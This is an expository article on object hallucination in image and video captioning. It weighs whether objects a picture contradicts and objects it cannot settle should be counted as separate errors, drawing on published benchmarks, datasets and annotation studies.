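# Intrinsic and extrinsic object hallucination in image captioning

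## Objects an image rules out and objects it cannot settle

An image captioning system writes a sentence that describes a picture. These sentences usually read well, but they sometimes name an object that the picture gives no reason to believe is there. Researchers call this error object hallucination. A blind reader who relies on the caption has no way to catch it.

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) print a photograph of a chest of drawers with four faulty captions. One caption puts a mirror on top of the chest and another puts a football there. Ji and colleagues say neither object is on top, and they list both captions under intrinsic object hallucination. The other two captions mention letters inside the drawers and a fan on the roof (presumably the ceiling). The photograph shows neither place, so it can't settle whether the letters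 or the fan are there. Ji and colleagues list these two captions under extrinsic object hallucination.

They define an intrinsic hallucination as a caption with "incorrect or definitely non-existent objects given the input image", and an extrinsic one as a caption with objects whose existence nobody can verify from the image. In plainer terms, the objects themselves are *contradicted objects*, such as the football, or *unverifiable objects*, such as the letters. Hallucinations can also involve attributes, counts and relations between things, but *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers only objects because they have the clearest right and wrong answers.

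The words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces hallucination, as a name for this kind of fault, to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source; work on automatic summaries then took up a closely related notion, and the split into two kinds became standard. Ji and colleagues illustrate the split with a news article. The article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so a summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts it. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine does something different, since the article neither mentions such trials nor excludes them. For captions the photograph takes the article's place. (A warning for anyone who reads further: some work on language models uses "extrinsic" in another sense. In *The Map of Misbelief*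 (2025) it means output with no grounding in the model's training data.)

At least one of the four captions, the one about the mirror, certainly came from a model. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) prints it word for word as the output of a captioning model called OFA-Large. The two papers share four authors, so the survey very likely took the caption from there. Ji and colleagues give no source for the football, the letters and the fan, and may have made them up as illustrations, so neither example of an unverifiable object is known to come from a model. The survey does include a real case from a related task, answering questions about a picture. Asked what one can see out of the window, a model answered "A parking lot", although there was no way to tell from the picture. Models therefore do produce this kind of content, at least when a question prompts them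 to.

### How a captioner arrives at a word

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes three parts of these models, which take in an image, usually along with text, and produce text about it. The vision encoder turns the image into numbers. In a common design, it cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 pixels by 16, and converts each square into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using the others, so that the numbers for one corner of a chest also carry some information about the room around it. A connecting part converts these lists into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the caption. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient, describes the same layout for most current large systems.

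The writing goes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Call the encoder's output *V*, and take a caption of just three tokens, *x*, *y* and *z* (a longer one only adds factors). The model assigns the whole caption a probability that is a product of smaller ones:

$$P(x, y, z \mid V) = P(x \mid V) \times P(y \mid V, x) \times P(z \mid V, x, y)$$

Each factor on the right is the probability of the next token given the image and the tokens already written. The model computes this probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token (the likeliest, or a random draw that favours likely ones), adds it to the caption and repeats.

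Suppose the caption so far is "a chest of drawers with a". The model's choice of the next word depends on both the image and which words tend to follow these in ordinary writing. The formula does not specify how much each counts, so the model learns this in training. A model's tendency to expect a word from the surrounding words, whatever the image shows, is called the language prior, and it can be strong enough to introduce an object into the caption on its own.

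In an example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), by Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, a captioner described a picture as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, but there was no fork. To see where the word might have come from, they built two simpler predictors. The one that used only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the one that used only the preceding words ranked fork first, ahead of spoon and bowl. One case proves little about captioners in general, but it illustrates how a captioner could produce "fork" from the preceding words alone, since it is a likely word after "broccoli and a".

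The model produces "letters" the same way it produces "drawers", by ranking tokens, and no separate step checks whether the image could confirm or rule out either object. The model computes probabilities, but the reader sees only the words. A caption therefore states a guessed object as plainly as a seen one, unless the model happens to write a word such as "possibly".

### Reference captions and two sets of pictures

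Captioning models learn from reference captions, which are descriptions written by people. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the human captions for each picture. Researchers then use other reference captions to score the model's captions for pictures it was not trained on.

The best-known collection is MSCOCO, a set of photographs that researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere gathered from the website Flickr. To find pictures with several objects in their usual surroundings, they searched for pairs of 80 object categories and for types of scene. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how paid online workers captioned the images. Each image got five captions, except for a random 5,000 test images that got 40, for a total of 1,026,459 captions. The workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and leave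 out unimportant details. They were also told not to describe what might have happened earlier or later, or what a person in the picture might be saying. These last rules forbid some kinds of guessing, but none of the rules specifically addresses objects hidden from view, such as those in a drawer.

A reference caption is thus a summary, so leaving an object out of it is weak evidence that the object is missing from the image. Chen and colleagues quantify this with a small model in which *p* is the probability that a writer uses a certain word when the thing is in the picture. If writers choose independently, the chance that *k* of them all leave it out is (1 − *p*) to the power *k*. For an elephant *p* is high, since hardly anyone describes a picture of an elephant without mentioning it. If only one writer in five would mention some ordinary object, five captions will all omit it about 33%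 of the time. With 40 captions the chance is roughly one in 7,500, but most images have five. So a captioner that names an object found in no reference caption may have hallucinated it, or may have noticed something real that five people left out. Because of this problem, Rohrbach and colleagues also used MSCOCO's labels for objects in its 80 categories.

The other collection is NoCaps ("novel object captioning at scale"), which has 15,100 images and 166,100 human captions, about eleven per image. Its images come from Open Images, a larger collection with 600 object classes. NoCaps tests how well a model trained on MSCOCO handles kinds of objects that its training captions did not cover. Dai and colleagues used MSCOCO to test models on familiar objects and NoCaps to test them on unfamiliar ones, and found that hallucination was much worse on NoCaps.

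### Supported, contradicted, left open

The difference between the football and the letters is a difference in how a picture bears on a claim, and there are three ways in which it can bear. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, define them for an image and a sentence. *Entailment* holds if the image contains enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is true. *Contradiction* holds if it contains enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is false. In every other case the relation is *neutral*: the evidence doesn't suffice for either conclusion. With *i* for the image, *h* for the sentence and ⊨ for "gives enough evidence for", the definitions become:

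- entailment: *i* ⊨ *h*
- contradiction: *i* ⊨ not-*h*
- neutral: neither *i* ⊨ *h* nor *i* ⊨ not-*h*

Xie and colleagues wanted a harder test of image understanding and were not specifically studying faulty captions, but their definitions apply to captions almost unchanged. Each object that a caption names can be restated as a sentence, such as "there is a football on top of the chest". The object is correct if the image entails the sentence, contradicted if the image contradicts it, and unverifiable if the sentence is neutral.

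Each object should be judged separately because a single label for the whole caption loses information. Suppose a caption mentions a chest, a football on top of it and letters inside, and the image shows the chest with no football on it but doesn't show what is inside. The football alone makes the caption a contradiction, and that label hides the fact that the image cannot settle whether the letters are there. Without the football, the caption would be neutral, even though the chest is visible.

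Whether an image rules out an object also depends on where the caption places it. The photograph rules out a football on top of the chest, but there could be one in the bottom drawer. The same noun can be contradicted in one caption and unverifiable in another. When a caption gives no location, someone has to decide how to read it. The photograph contradicts "A chest of drawers and a football" if the caption means that both are visible, but can't settle it if the caption describes the room. Rohrbach's fork is ambiguous in the same way, since a fork on the plate would have been visible, but one beside the plate could be just outside the frame.

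Even the mirror is hard to classify. The human reference caption that Dai and colleagues print next to OFA-Large's output describes a dresser with all its drawers closed "and something on top". The person who wrote it either could not tell what the object was or chose not to say. If a viewer can see that the object is a box, say, then the mirror is a contradicted object. If the object is only a dim shape, the picture hardly gives enough evidence to rule out a mirror, and the mirror would be neutral by the definitions of Xie and colleagues. Dai and colleagues write that the mirror "cannot be found in the image", which is a weaker claim than that the image excludes it. Ji and colleagues go further and state that there is no mirror, which may well be true of the photograph. But both definitions depend on the phrase "enough evidence", and neither paper specifies how much is enough.

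### Unverifiable is not the same as false

There may really be letters in the drawers. If the owner of the chest opened one and found a bundle of them, the caption would turn out to be true but would still be unverifiable from the photograph, because "unverifiable" describes how a claim relates to the image, not whether it is true of the world. The image shows that a mentioned object was absent only when it contradicts the caption. If the picture gives enough evidence that no football is on the chest, then (trick photography aside) no football was there when it was taken.

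An image by definition cannot show whether an unverifiable object is present, so measuring how often captioners get such objects wrong would require a second photograph or a visit to the room. Some guesses are also much more likely to be right than others. A kitchen just out of frame very probably has a sink, but there is little basis for guessing whether a particular drawer contains letters. The neutral label covers both cases because it records only that the evidence is insufficient, not how insufficient it is.

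Ji and colleagues make the same point about text. They write that an extrinsic hallucination "is not always erroneous", because the added material may come from correct outside knowledge, and then it can make the text more informative. They add that most researchers still treat such material with caution, since nobody can check it against the source. Recent definitions tend to put both kinds of hallucination under one name. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, count as hallucination any content that contradicts the image or that the image does not support, and *OmniHallu* (2026) has nearly the same wording. These definitions group claims that the image shows to be false with claims that could be true, although Ji and colleagues hold that the two call for different treatment.

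## The case for treating them as two kinds of error

Suppose someone has to check the captions about the football and the letters. She can look at the photograph again, see nothing like a football on top of the chest, and delete the word. Looking again won't tell her whether there are letters in the drawers, and neither would a sharper photograph, because the drawers are shut. Either somebody opens them, or she has to decide how captions in general should treat things that nobody can see.

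The main reason to keep the two errors apart is that a system that names a contradicted object failed to use evidence it had, while even a system that read images better could not determine whether an unverifiable object was present.

A combined count of both kinds of error doesn't show how many of them an object detector could correct. Two captioners, A and B, could each name ten unsupported objects per hundred captions. Suppose the image contradicts nine of A's errors and leaves one unverifiable, while B has one contradicted and nine unverifiable. A perfect object detector, which corrects every mistake that the image can expose, would reduce A's errors from ten to one, but B's only from ten to nine.

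### From news summaries to captions

Ji and colleagues took their two categories from earlier work on text, including *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of news summaries. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles from a collection that pairs BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries by the journalists. Each article had five summaries, one from the journalist and one from each of four models. Three trained annotators read all 2,500 summaries alongside their articles, marked the words in each summary that the article did not support, and labelled each marked passage intrinsic or extrinsic. In a second round, the annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the models' unfaithful summaries were true. All figures below are percentages of the 500 summaries from each source, and a summary counts only if all three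 annotators agreed.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Intrinsic, but summary true | Extrinsic | Extrinsic, but summary true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN (can copy words from the article) | 19.9 | 0.4 | 63.3 | 2.2 |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7 | 0.8 | 71.5 | 5.0 |
| TRANS2S | 19.1 | 1.4 | 68.1 | 3.4 |
| BERTS2S (pretrained on other text) | 16.9 | 1.8 | 64.1 | 6.6 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | not judged | 73.1 | not judged |

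The journalists' row is the best evidence here for using two categories. Journalists added outside material more often than any of the models, but they garbled the article's own material less than half as often. At least one of the two kinds of hallucination appears in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, against 73.1% for BERTS2S, so a combined count ranks the journalists lower. Part of this is peculiar to the collection, since the journalists wrote these sentences to introduce the articles and were free to put new facts in them. Still, the combined count is the wrong measure, because it ranks the journalists below BERTS2S for knowing more than they put in the article.

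Unverifiable additions were seldom true here, so the truth figures give less support for separating them from contradictions. Maynez and colleagues put the share of erroneous extrinsic hallucinations at over 90%, though their own figures give just under 90% for BERTS2S and between 93% and 97% for the other three models. "Erroneous" is a strict label, because it covers every summary that the three annotators did not all judge true as a whole, even if it contains a correct addition next to a mistake. In one of their examples, a model correctly supplied the year of an election, 2016, but got the candidate's name wrong.

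The extrinsic additions were also not clearly more likely to be true than the intrinsic ones. For BERTS2S, about one in ten of each kind were true. This is partly because Maynez and colleagues sort errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic error misuses something in the article, and an extrinsic one brings in something from outside. One model's summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, so the error is intrinsic, although Maynez and colleagues say only that the article "does not confirm" it. An intrinsic error can therefore be a claim that the article neither confirms nor contradicts.

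They sorted errors by origin because they suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor internal representation of the document, and extrinsic errors from a text-writing component that continues the text as an ordinary language model would. The captioning counterparts would be a weak vision encoder and a strong language prior. PTGEN, which can copy from the article, fits this idea because it had the fewest extrinsic errors and the most intrinsic ones. But the differences are small, and on intrinsic errors only the journalists' summaries differed significantly from the rest.

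The boundary is easier to see in machine translation. Ji and colleagues give an example, credited to Zhou and colleagues, of a Chinese sentence meaning "Mike goes to the bookstore on Thursday". The translation "Jerry doesn't go to the bookstore on Thursday" is intrinsic because it gets the name wrong and reverses the verb. The translation in which Mike "happily" goes "with his friend" is extrinsic. Those additions may well be true, but they are still mistakes because a translation should convey only what the sentence says. In open-ended conversation, however, Ji and colleagues find it acceptable for a system to bring up a relevant fact that nobody supplied. Tasks differ much more in how far they can tolerate unsupported additions than in how far they can tolerate contradictions. Counting the two separately lets an evaluator set a different tolerance for additions in each task.

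### Would different remedies follow?

Ji and colleagues conclude that the two kinds "need to be treated differently with diverse mitigation strategies". This is a recommendation more than a finding. Earlier in the same survey, they call separate methods only "worth exploring" and report that most published methods do not distinguish the two kinds. They add that research had concentrated on intrinsic hallucination because the extrinsic kind is harder to reduce. In their pages on captioning, they list three remedies but assign none to either kind.

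The argument from the shut drawers supports the recommendation better than the survey's own evidence does, and it may be even stronger for pictures than for text. For extrinsic errors, Ji and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from fact-checking, which means checking a claim against an outside source. That could work for a summary about vaccine trials in China, or for a caption that gives a famous church a crypt. It won't work for the letters, because no reference source describes this particular chest of drawers. The system can use outside knowledge of what people tend to keep in drawers, then leave the object out, mark it as a guess, or risk naming it, none of which involves examining the image more closely.

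The case for two categories requires only that some remedies work on one kind of error and not the other, and a better detector is one such remedy. Other remedies may work on both. For example, a captioner instructed to name only what is visible in the image would avoid both errors if it could follow the instruction.

### A test for sorting objects

None of this is any use unless people can decide which kind of error they are looking at. The definitions of entailment and contradiction leave "enough evidence" open, but three questions make it more concrete:

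1. Where does the caption place the object?
2. Does the image show that place?
3. Does it show the place clearly enough that a viewer would recognise the object if it were there?

An object mentioned in a caption is contradicted if the image clearly shows where the object would be and it isn't there, and is normally unverifiable if the image doesn't show that place clearly or at all.

An object hidden inside another usually can't be verified because it isn't visible. The closed drawer is one case, and a more common one is the caption "a cup of coffee" for a photograph that shows a mug from the side but not the coffee in it. However, a picture can rule out some contents without showing the inside. A caption that puts an elephant in the drawer is wrong because the chest is visibly too small to hold one. A hidden object is therefore unverifiable only if nothing else in the picture shows whether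 it could be there.

The same is true of objects outside the frame. If the plate of broccoli fills the picture, the fork that a captioner added is unverifiable, because it could be lying beside the plate, out of view. A picture that showed the whole table without a fork would contradict the caption.

With blurred or tiny objects, the relevant part of the scene is in view but may not be clear enough to check. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide of a square 20 metres across, each pixel covers 5 millimetres, so a coin 25 millimetres wide spans five pixels. A careful viewer might see that something is there, but could hardly tell that it is a coin. If the picture is shrunk to 400 pixels wide for the model, the coin is only half a pixel wide and is lost, though a bicycle would still be visible. An object that is contradicted by the original photograph may therefore be unverifiable from the copy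 that the model receives. The original seems the better standard for judging captions, since it is what the caption is meant to describe, but some errors counted as "failures to look" under that standard are caused by low resolution.

A caption may mention things that leave no visible trace, such as sugar dissolved in a glass of tea or a smell of gas in a kitchen. Even when the glass is in full view and in sharp focus, the sugar can't be verified from the image, because the tea would look the same without it.

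The hardest cases are captions that don't say where the objects are, like the earlier one that names just a chest of drawers and a football. The first question can't be answered for these captions without deciding whether they describe the frame or the room. Such captions are very common, so two research groups with different rules for reading them could sort the same captions and report quite different proportions of the two errors. The test doesn't determine which rule to use, so groups applying it have to state their own.

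### The distinction at work in video

Researchers have used the two categories most explicitly in video. *VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,800 yes-or-no questions about 948 videos. Three of its five categories are intrinsic: objects and their relations, the timing of events, and finer details such as counts or text on screen. The other two split extrinsic errors into factual ones, which agree with general knowledge but are not supported by the video, and non-factual ones, which cover the rest. That split goes back to work on summaries, where *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) labels names and other entities as factual, non-factual or intrinsic hallucinations.

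For most of the factual questions, Wang and colleagues cut the final steps from instructional videos. One item in the *VideoHallucer* data uses a video about beef tacos. The basic question is whether, based on the video, one should drain off the fat, and the right answer is yes. The paired question is whether one should fill the shells and add sour cream, cheese and lettuce. The right answer is no because the clip lacks that step, even though it is a normal part of making tacos. For the non-factual questions, annotators altered the same basic questions to include something false.

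A model scores only if it gets both questions of a pair right. Tossing a coin would earn 25%, and answering yes to everything would earn nothing. GPT-4o led the models at 53.3%, against 85% for three human volunteers. These results are history by now (the leaderboard on the *VideoHallucer* website has no entry later than June 2024), but the pattern across categories still matters for the argument. The scores are percentages of pairs:

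| Model | Objects and relations | Timing | Details | Extrinsic factual | Extrinsic non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52 | 18.5 | 53.5 | 16.5 | 48.5 |
| PLLaVA | 60 | 23.5 | 57 | 9.5 | 40.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO | 51.5 | 28 | 38 | 14 | 28.5 |
| Video-LLaVA | 34.5 | 13.5 | 12 | 3 | 26 |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the intrinsic categories average 41.3% and the extrinsic ones 32.5%, a gap of about 9 points. Within the extrinsic kind, the gap between factual and non-factual is 32 points. This second comparison is cleaner because the two categories share their videos and basic questions, whereas the extrinsic videos are on average far longer than the intrinsic ones. The benchmark therefore shows that kinds of hallucination differ, but the clearest difference is within the extrinsic kind, between additions that sound right and additions that don't. Wang and colleagues also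 report that larger models did better on non-factual questions but little better on factual ones.

Wang and colleagues then tried a remedy called Self-PEP, in which the model gathers visual information, answers, explains its answer, and answers again. Scores on factual questions rose for ten of eleven models. (They say all models improved, but LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO fell from 14% to 11%.) Scores on timing rose for only five. One remedy can therefore reduce one kind of error and worsen another, as we would expect if the categories were separate. But scores on details and non-factual additions, one intrinsic and the other extrinsic, each rose for eight of the eleven models.

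The yes-or-no format causes a deeper problem because it has no option for "the video doesn't settle this", so a model has to answer no to both unverifiable and contradicted claims. Anyone can also check whether a lecture video contains a certain statement by watching to the end, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe the factual items as agreeing with world knowledge but contradicting "the video context". A good score shows that a model can resist agreeing with plausible additions, but not that it can tell a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it.

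Researchers still use the benchmark in 2026, and *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2026) describes all five of its categories. Other papers report only a total. In *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 51.96% to 53.30%, close to GPT-4o's score in 2024. Their method compares the model's usual predictions with those it makes when it attends less to the video, and favours answers that depend on the video. Because they report one score per model, readers can't tell which kind of error became rarer.

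Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*, object that such scores do not show where an error arose. On a separate set of long videos, they gave three systems either the stretch that held the answer or a random stretch of the same length. The right stretch raised accuracy by about 17 points, while spoiling half the frames within it changed accuracy by at most about 5 points. No VideoHallucer score detectably predicted how much a system depended on being shown the right stretch, although with only nine configurations they could have missed a real link. If this carries over to VideoHallucer, a model whose error is labelled "intrinsic" because it contradicts the video may have misread the relevant moment or never looked at it.

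Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distorted or Fabricated?*, divide errors differently. Their survey separates distortion, where the video shows the relevant events but the model gets their order, duration or identity wrong, from fabrication, where the output has no clear visual basis. Saying that a person is standing up is distortion if the video shows them sitting down, and fabrication if it shows no such movement. Applied to captions, this scheme would class both the football and the letters as fabrications. It also fits VideoHallucer badly, since Huang and colleagues file the whole benchmark under errors of duration. They list its best score as 37.8%, which was Gemini's and not GPT-4o's.

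### The same two words in other papers

Some papers on language models define "extrinsic" hallucination relative to the model's training data, not its input. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does so because people now often ask a model a question without giving it a document, so there is no source text to compare the answer with. It classes hallucinations as intrinsic when they are inconsistent with the input, and this includes content that the input merely does not support.

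The letters in the drawer are extrinsic by the definition Ji and colleagues gave in 2022. By the wording of *HalluLens*, they are intrinsic, because the input does not support them and the training data presumably contains nothing about this particular chest. The caption and the photograph are the same in both cases. Only the definition differs, even though Ji and Bang co-wrote both papers.

The 2022 survey isn't fully consistent either. When discussing future measures, it calls a passage intrinsic if it is "wrong or nonsensical" and extrinsic if it is absent from the source. The football is both wrong and absent from the photograph, so it fits both descriptions. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers would classify the letters and the football the same way.

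## The case for counting every unsupported object as one error

People normally read a caption under a photograph as a description of what the photograph shows. Read this way, the caption with the fan means that the picture shows a fan, not only that the room has one. That is false because the picture doesn't include the ceiling, and anyone can check this by looking at the picture, without visiting the room. On this reading, the fan that Ji and colleagues list as extrinsic is an ordinary mistake, like the football.

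The argument replaces the sentence "there is a fan on the ceiling" (*h*) with "this picture shows a fan on the ceiling" (*k*). The image *i* supports neither *h* nor not-*h*, but it entails not-*k*, written *i* ⊨ not-*k* in the notation of visual entailment.

The number of unverifiable objects reclassified as contradicted depends on whether "shows" means that the object lies within the borders of the picture or, more strictly, that a viewer could recognise it there.

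| Object named | If the caption describes the room | If it describes what lies within the frame | If it describes what a viewer can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football on top of the chest | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted |
| Fan on a ceiling outside the frame | unverifiable | contradicted | contradicted |
| Letters in a closed drawer | unverifiable | unverifiable | contradicted |
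| Coin too small to make out | unverifiable | unverifiable | contradicted |

On the middle reading, the letters and the coin both still count as unverifiable objects. The drawer is within the frame, so any letters inside it are too. If the smudge on the pavement is a coin, the picture does show a coin, though unclearly.

The strict reading turns all four into contradictions, but only by making every unsupported object false by definition, since "a viewer can recognise letters here" means almost the same as "the picture gives enough evidence of letters". It also counts "a cup of coffee" as an error for a mug photographed from the side, though few people would call that caption false. The middle reading is more believable, and it removes only the objects outside the frame from the unverifiable group.

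That still helps the one-error view, because it changes which errors a better object detector can fix. Suppose a captioner names nine unverifiable objects per hundred captions, six of them outside the frame. If captions are treated as descriptions of the room, even a perfect detector can't settle whether any of the nine are there. If they are treated as descriptions of the frame, an object such as a fan can be deleted when the detector doesn't find it in the picture. Deleting the six objects outside the frame leaves three errors.

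### What the caption writers were told

Since models learn from human captions, the instructions given to caption writers are some evidence about whether a caption should cover only what is in the frame or the wider scene. In MSCOCO the evidence is mixed. Workers saw the instruction "Please describe the image", which favours describing only what is in the frame. But the first rule was to describe the important parts of "the scene", and a scene can extend past the edge of a photograph. A ban on proper names excluded another kind of guess, but no rule prohibited mentioning a sink just out of view.

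In their small model of word choice, Chen and colleagues assume that a writer uses a word only when the object is in the image. They call this a simplification, and the model fits their data fairly well. But the fit is weak support for the assumption, because if one writer in five mentions a fork, the counts are the same whether four writers left out a real fork or one writer invented it.

Some researchers have adopted the frame reading as an explicit rule, but MSCOCO's designers did not write it down. Chen and colleagues credit earlier work by Hodosh and colleagues as an inspiration, and *Practical Comparable Data Collection for Low-Resource Languages via Images* (2020) reproduces instructions translated from that work. Those instructions ask for the people, animals and objects "you see depicted in the image". *STAIR Captions* (2017), a set of 820,310 Japanese captions for the MSCOCO photographs,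 required workers to describe only what is happening in an image and the things it displays. Its makers inspected samples and removed captions that broke the rules.

*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found that Dutch and German writers went beyond what a picture showed, as earlier work had found for English writers. They often assumed that a woman with an infant was the mother, and for one image writers in all three languages suggested that the woman was the grandmother. These guesses show that many writers interpret a picture when asked to describe it, and a model trained on such captions learns to do the same. They don't show that writers often name unseen objects, because the guesses are about who people are.

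Another argument for the one-error view avoids the dispute about frames and rooms, because an unsupported object need not be false to be an error. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) points out that it makes sense to require a caption to follow from its image, but that requiring everything in the image to follow from the caption is too strong, since a caption need only cover the most important things. That leaves a single test for hallucination, which is whether the image entails the caption (*i* ⊨ *h*). The football, the fan, the letters and the coin all fail this test, whichever column of the table one prefers.

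### A reader who cannot check

The single test does not explain why a guess that may well be true is a problem. The better reason to count every unsupported object as an error is that a blind reader cannot tell which objects are guesses. Suppose a captioner names 100 objects, of which 90 are plainly visible and ten are guesses, and four of the guesses are right. A sighted reader can compare the caption with the picture and see which ten to doubt, but a blind reader gets 100 objects stated with equal confidence, 94 of them correct. If she trusts them all equally, she treats each guess as 94% likely to be right, when only 40% of the guesses are. It doesn't help her that some of the wrong guesses contradict the image and others merely go beyond it.

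The argument can apply even to correct guesses. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, holds that a statement is a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue, even when it is literally true. One example is a basketball report which says that a player led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter does not discuss captions, but the criterion also applies to them. If a caption mentions letters that are in the drawer but not visible in the photograph, it is true of the room, but a reader who can't see the photograph will wrongly believe that it shows them.

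But this is an argument against unmarked guesses, and "there may be letters in the drawers" would not mislead her. It therefore supports one category for everything a caption states flatly without support, and leaves hedged guesses out. (Blind readers also differ in how they weigh correctness against coverage, as Rohrbach and colleagues note.)

### SHEEP: one definition of hallucination, five labels

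Mickus and colleagues applied roughly this rule in SHEEP, a dataset for testing programs that detect hallucinations. Each of its 20,000 samples consists of an image, a question about it and an answer, with 5,000 samples each in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five vision-language models (Gemma 3, InternVL3, MiniCPM-V 4.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL) produced 18,400 of the answers. The team picked half of these at random and used Gemma 3 as a judge to help pick the other half, so that rarer errors would be better represented. The remaining 1,600 answers contain deliberate mistakes. People wrote 400 of them from scratch, and the team machine-translated each into the other three languages and corrected the translations.

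SHEEP takes its images and questions from two deliberately difficult collections, which include false-premise questions and oddities such as three-legged cats. It therefore doesn't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary captions.

Three annotators judged each sample, out of a pool of about twelve per language, mostly European university students. They marked the shortest stretches of text that would need changing and gave each stretch one of five labels:

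- *invention*, for something not present in the image
- *mischaracterisation*, for something present but wrongly described
- *OCR problem*, for misread text
- *miscounting*
- *other*

None of these separates contradicted objects from unverifiable ones. The guidelines count "a dog nearby" as an invention when no dog is visible. The label is the same whether "nearby" means in the foreground, which the image contradicts, or around the corner, which the image can't confirm or rule out. The football and the letters would presumably both be inventions too.

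Mickus and colleagues decided against a separate category for claims that go beyond the image. They count a factual claim as a hallucination if the image can't verify it. For example, "This is a beach in Thailand" counts as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach. But their guidelines accept "This is a street in Paris" as a plausible visual inference if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, even though the tower doesn't prove the location, since Las Vegas has a copy. So even a single definition of hallucination requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough.

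The treatment of hedges is less clear. The paper states that annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", because they are desirable. The guidelines tell annotators to leave the hedge unmarked but to judge the claim it qualifies. An annotator who followed the guidelines literally might mark "Thailand" in "this is possibly Thailand". The argument from the blind reader supports the paper's version.

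The table gives agreement among annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What annotators had to agree on | Random answers | Preselected answers | Human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer contains a hallucination | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Which type, where all agree that it contains one | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

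For a yes-or-no question, the version of alpha in the first row equals twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus one. Two annotators therefore agreed about 70% of the time on random answers and 78% on human-written ones, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. The second row uses a different version of alpha, so it doesn't show that annotators agree more easily on types than on presence. On the preselected answers, the stretches of text that two annotators marked overlapped by 42% on average (characters both marked, divided by characters either marked). Counting only overlaps with the same label reduced this to 31%.

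These figures are modest. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that 74.7% of the English training answers contain at least one marked span, but a span counts as marked even if only one of three annotators marked it. The human-written answers probably did best in part because their writers had to deliberately include a mistake that was "discoverable given the image". That instruction favours contradictions, which annotators may find easier to agree on than claims the image leaves open. This can't be confirmed from SHEEP, because nobody recorded which mistakes were contradictions and which were claims the image leaves open.

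### Does one label hide too much?

The main objection to a single category is that it doesn't show what needs repair. Captioners A and B, with ten errors each, would get the same score, though a better detector would help A far more. Van Deemter makes a related objection, that broad categories combine kinds of misinformation that carry different risks. He applies it to the two categories of Ji and colleagues as well as to a single category.

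Reiter objects to yes-or-no labels too, because some errors do far more damage than others. In a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting is much more serious than wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was. This is a good reason to record severity, but it gives little reason to separate contradicted objects from unverifiable ones. A caption that invents a bottle of medicine just out of view could do more harm than one that invents a football where the image clearly shows there isn't one.

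Defenders of the single category can reply that a label is useful only if annotators can apply it. Mickus and colleagues kept their scheme small to avoid confusion, but when annotators chose a different error type from the one the writer or the Gemma 3 judge had assigned, they still often swapped invention and mischaracterisation. If a picture shows a van and the answer mentions a bus, the model may have misnamed the van or made up a bus, and the annotator has to guess which.

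Common practice also leans towards one category. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination in text and found that the most common approach, used in 24 of them, was to treat it as a single phenomenon. Definitions were generally vague about whether an error had to contradict the source or only go beyond it. In captioning, the automatic measure CHAIR classifies each object as either hallucinated or not, and *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* still used it in 2026. This doesn't prove that annotators would fail with two labels, since most of these researchers didn't ask them to use two.

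Some evidence suggests that annotators could make this distinction. For *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), checkers reviewed 150 caption sentences already labelled as contradicted. They found that 139 did conflict with the image, three were correct, and eight were ambiguous or concerned something partly hidden. Agreement was high, with a kappa (a measure closely related to alpha) of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. But most of these were already clear cases when the checkers saw them, and sorting a raw mixture of errors is harder. In text, *HotelCheckSpan*, a dataset of hotel summaries, has separate labels for "Incorrect" and "Not Checkable", so researchers can at least ask annotators to make the distinction.

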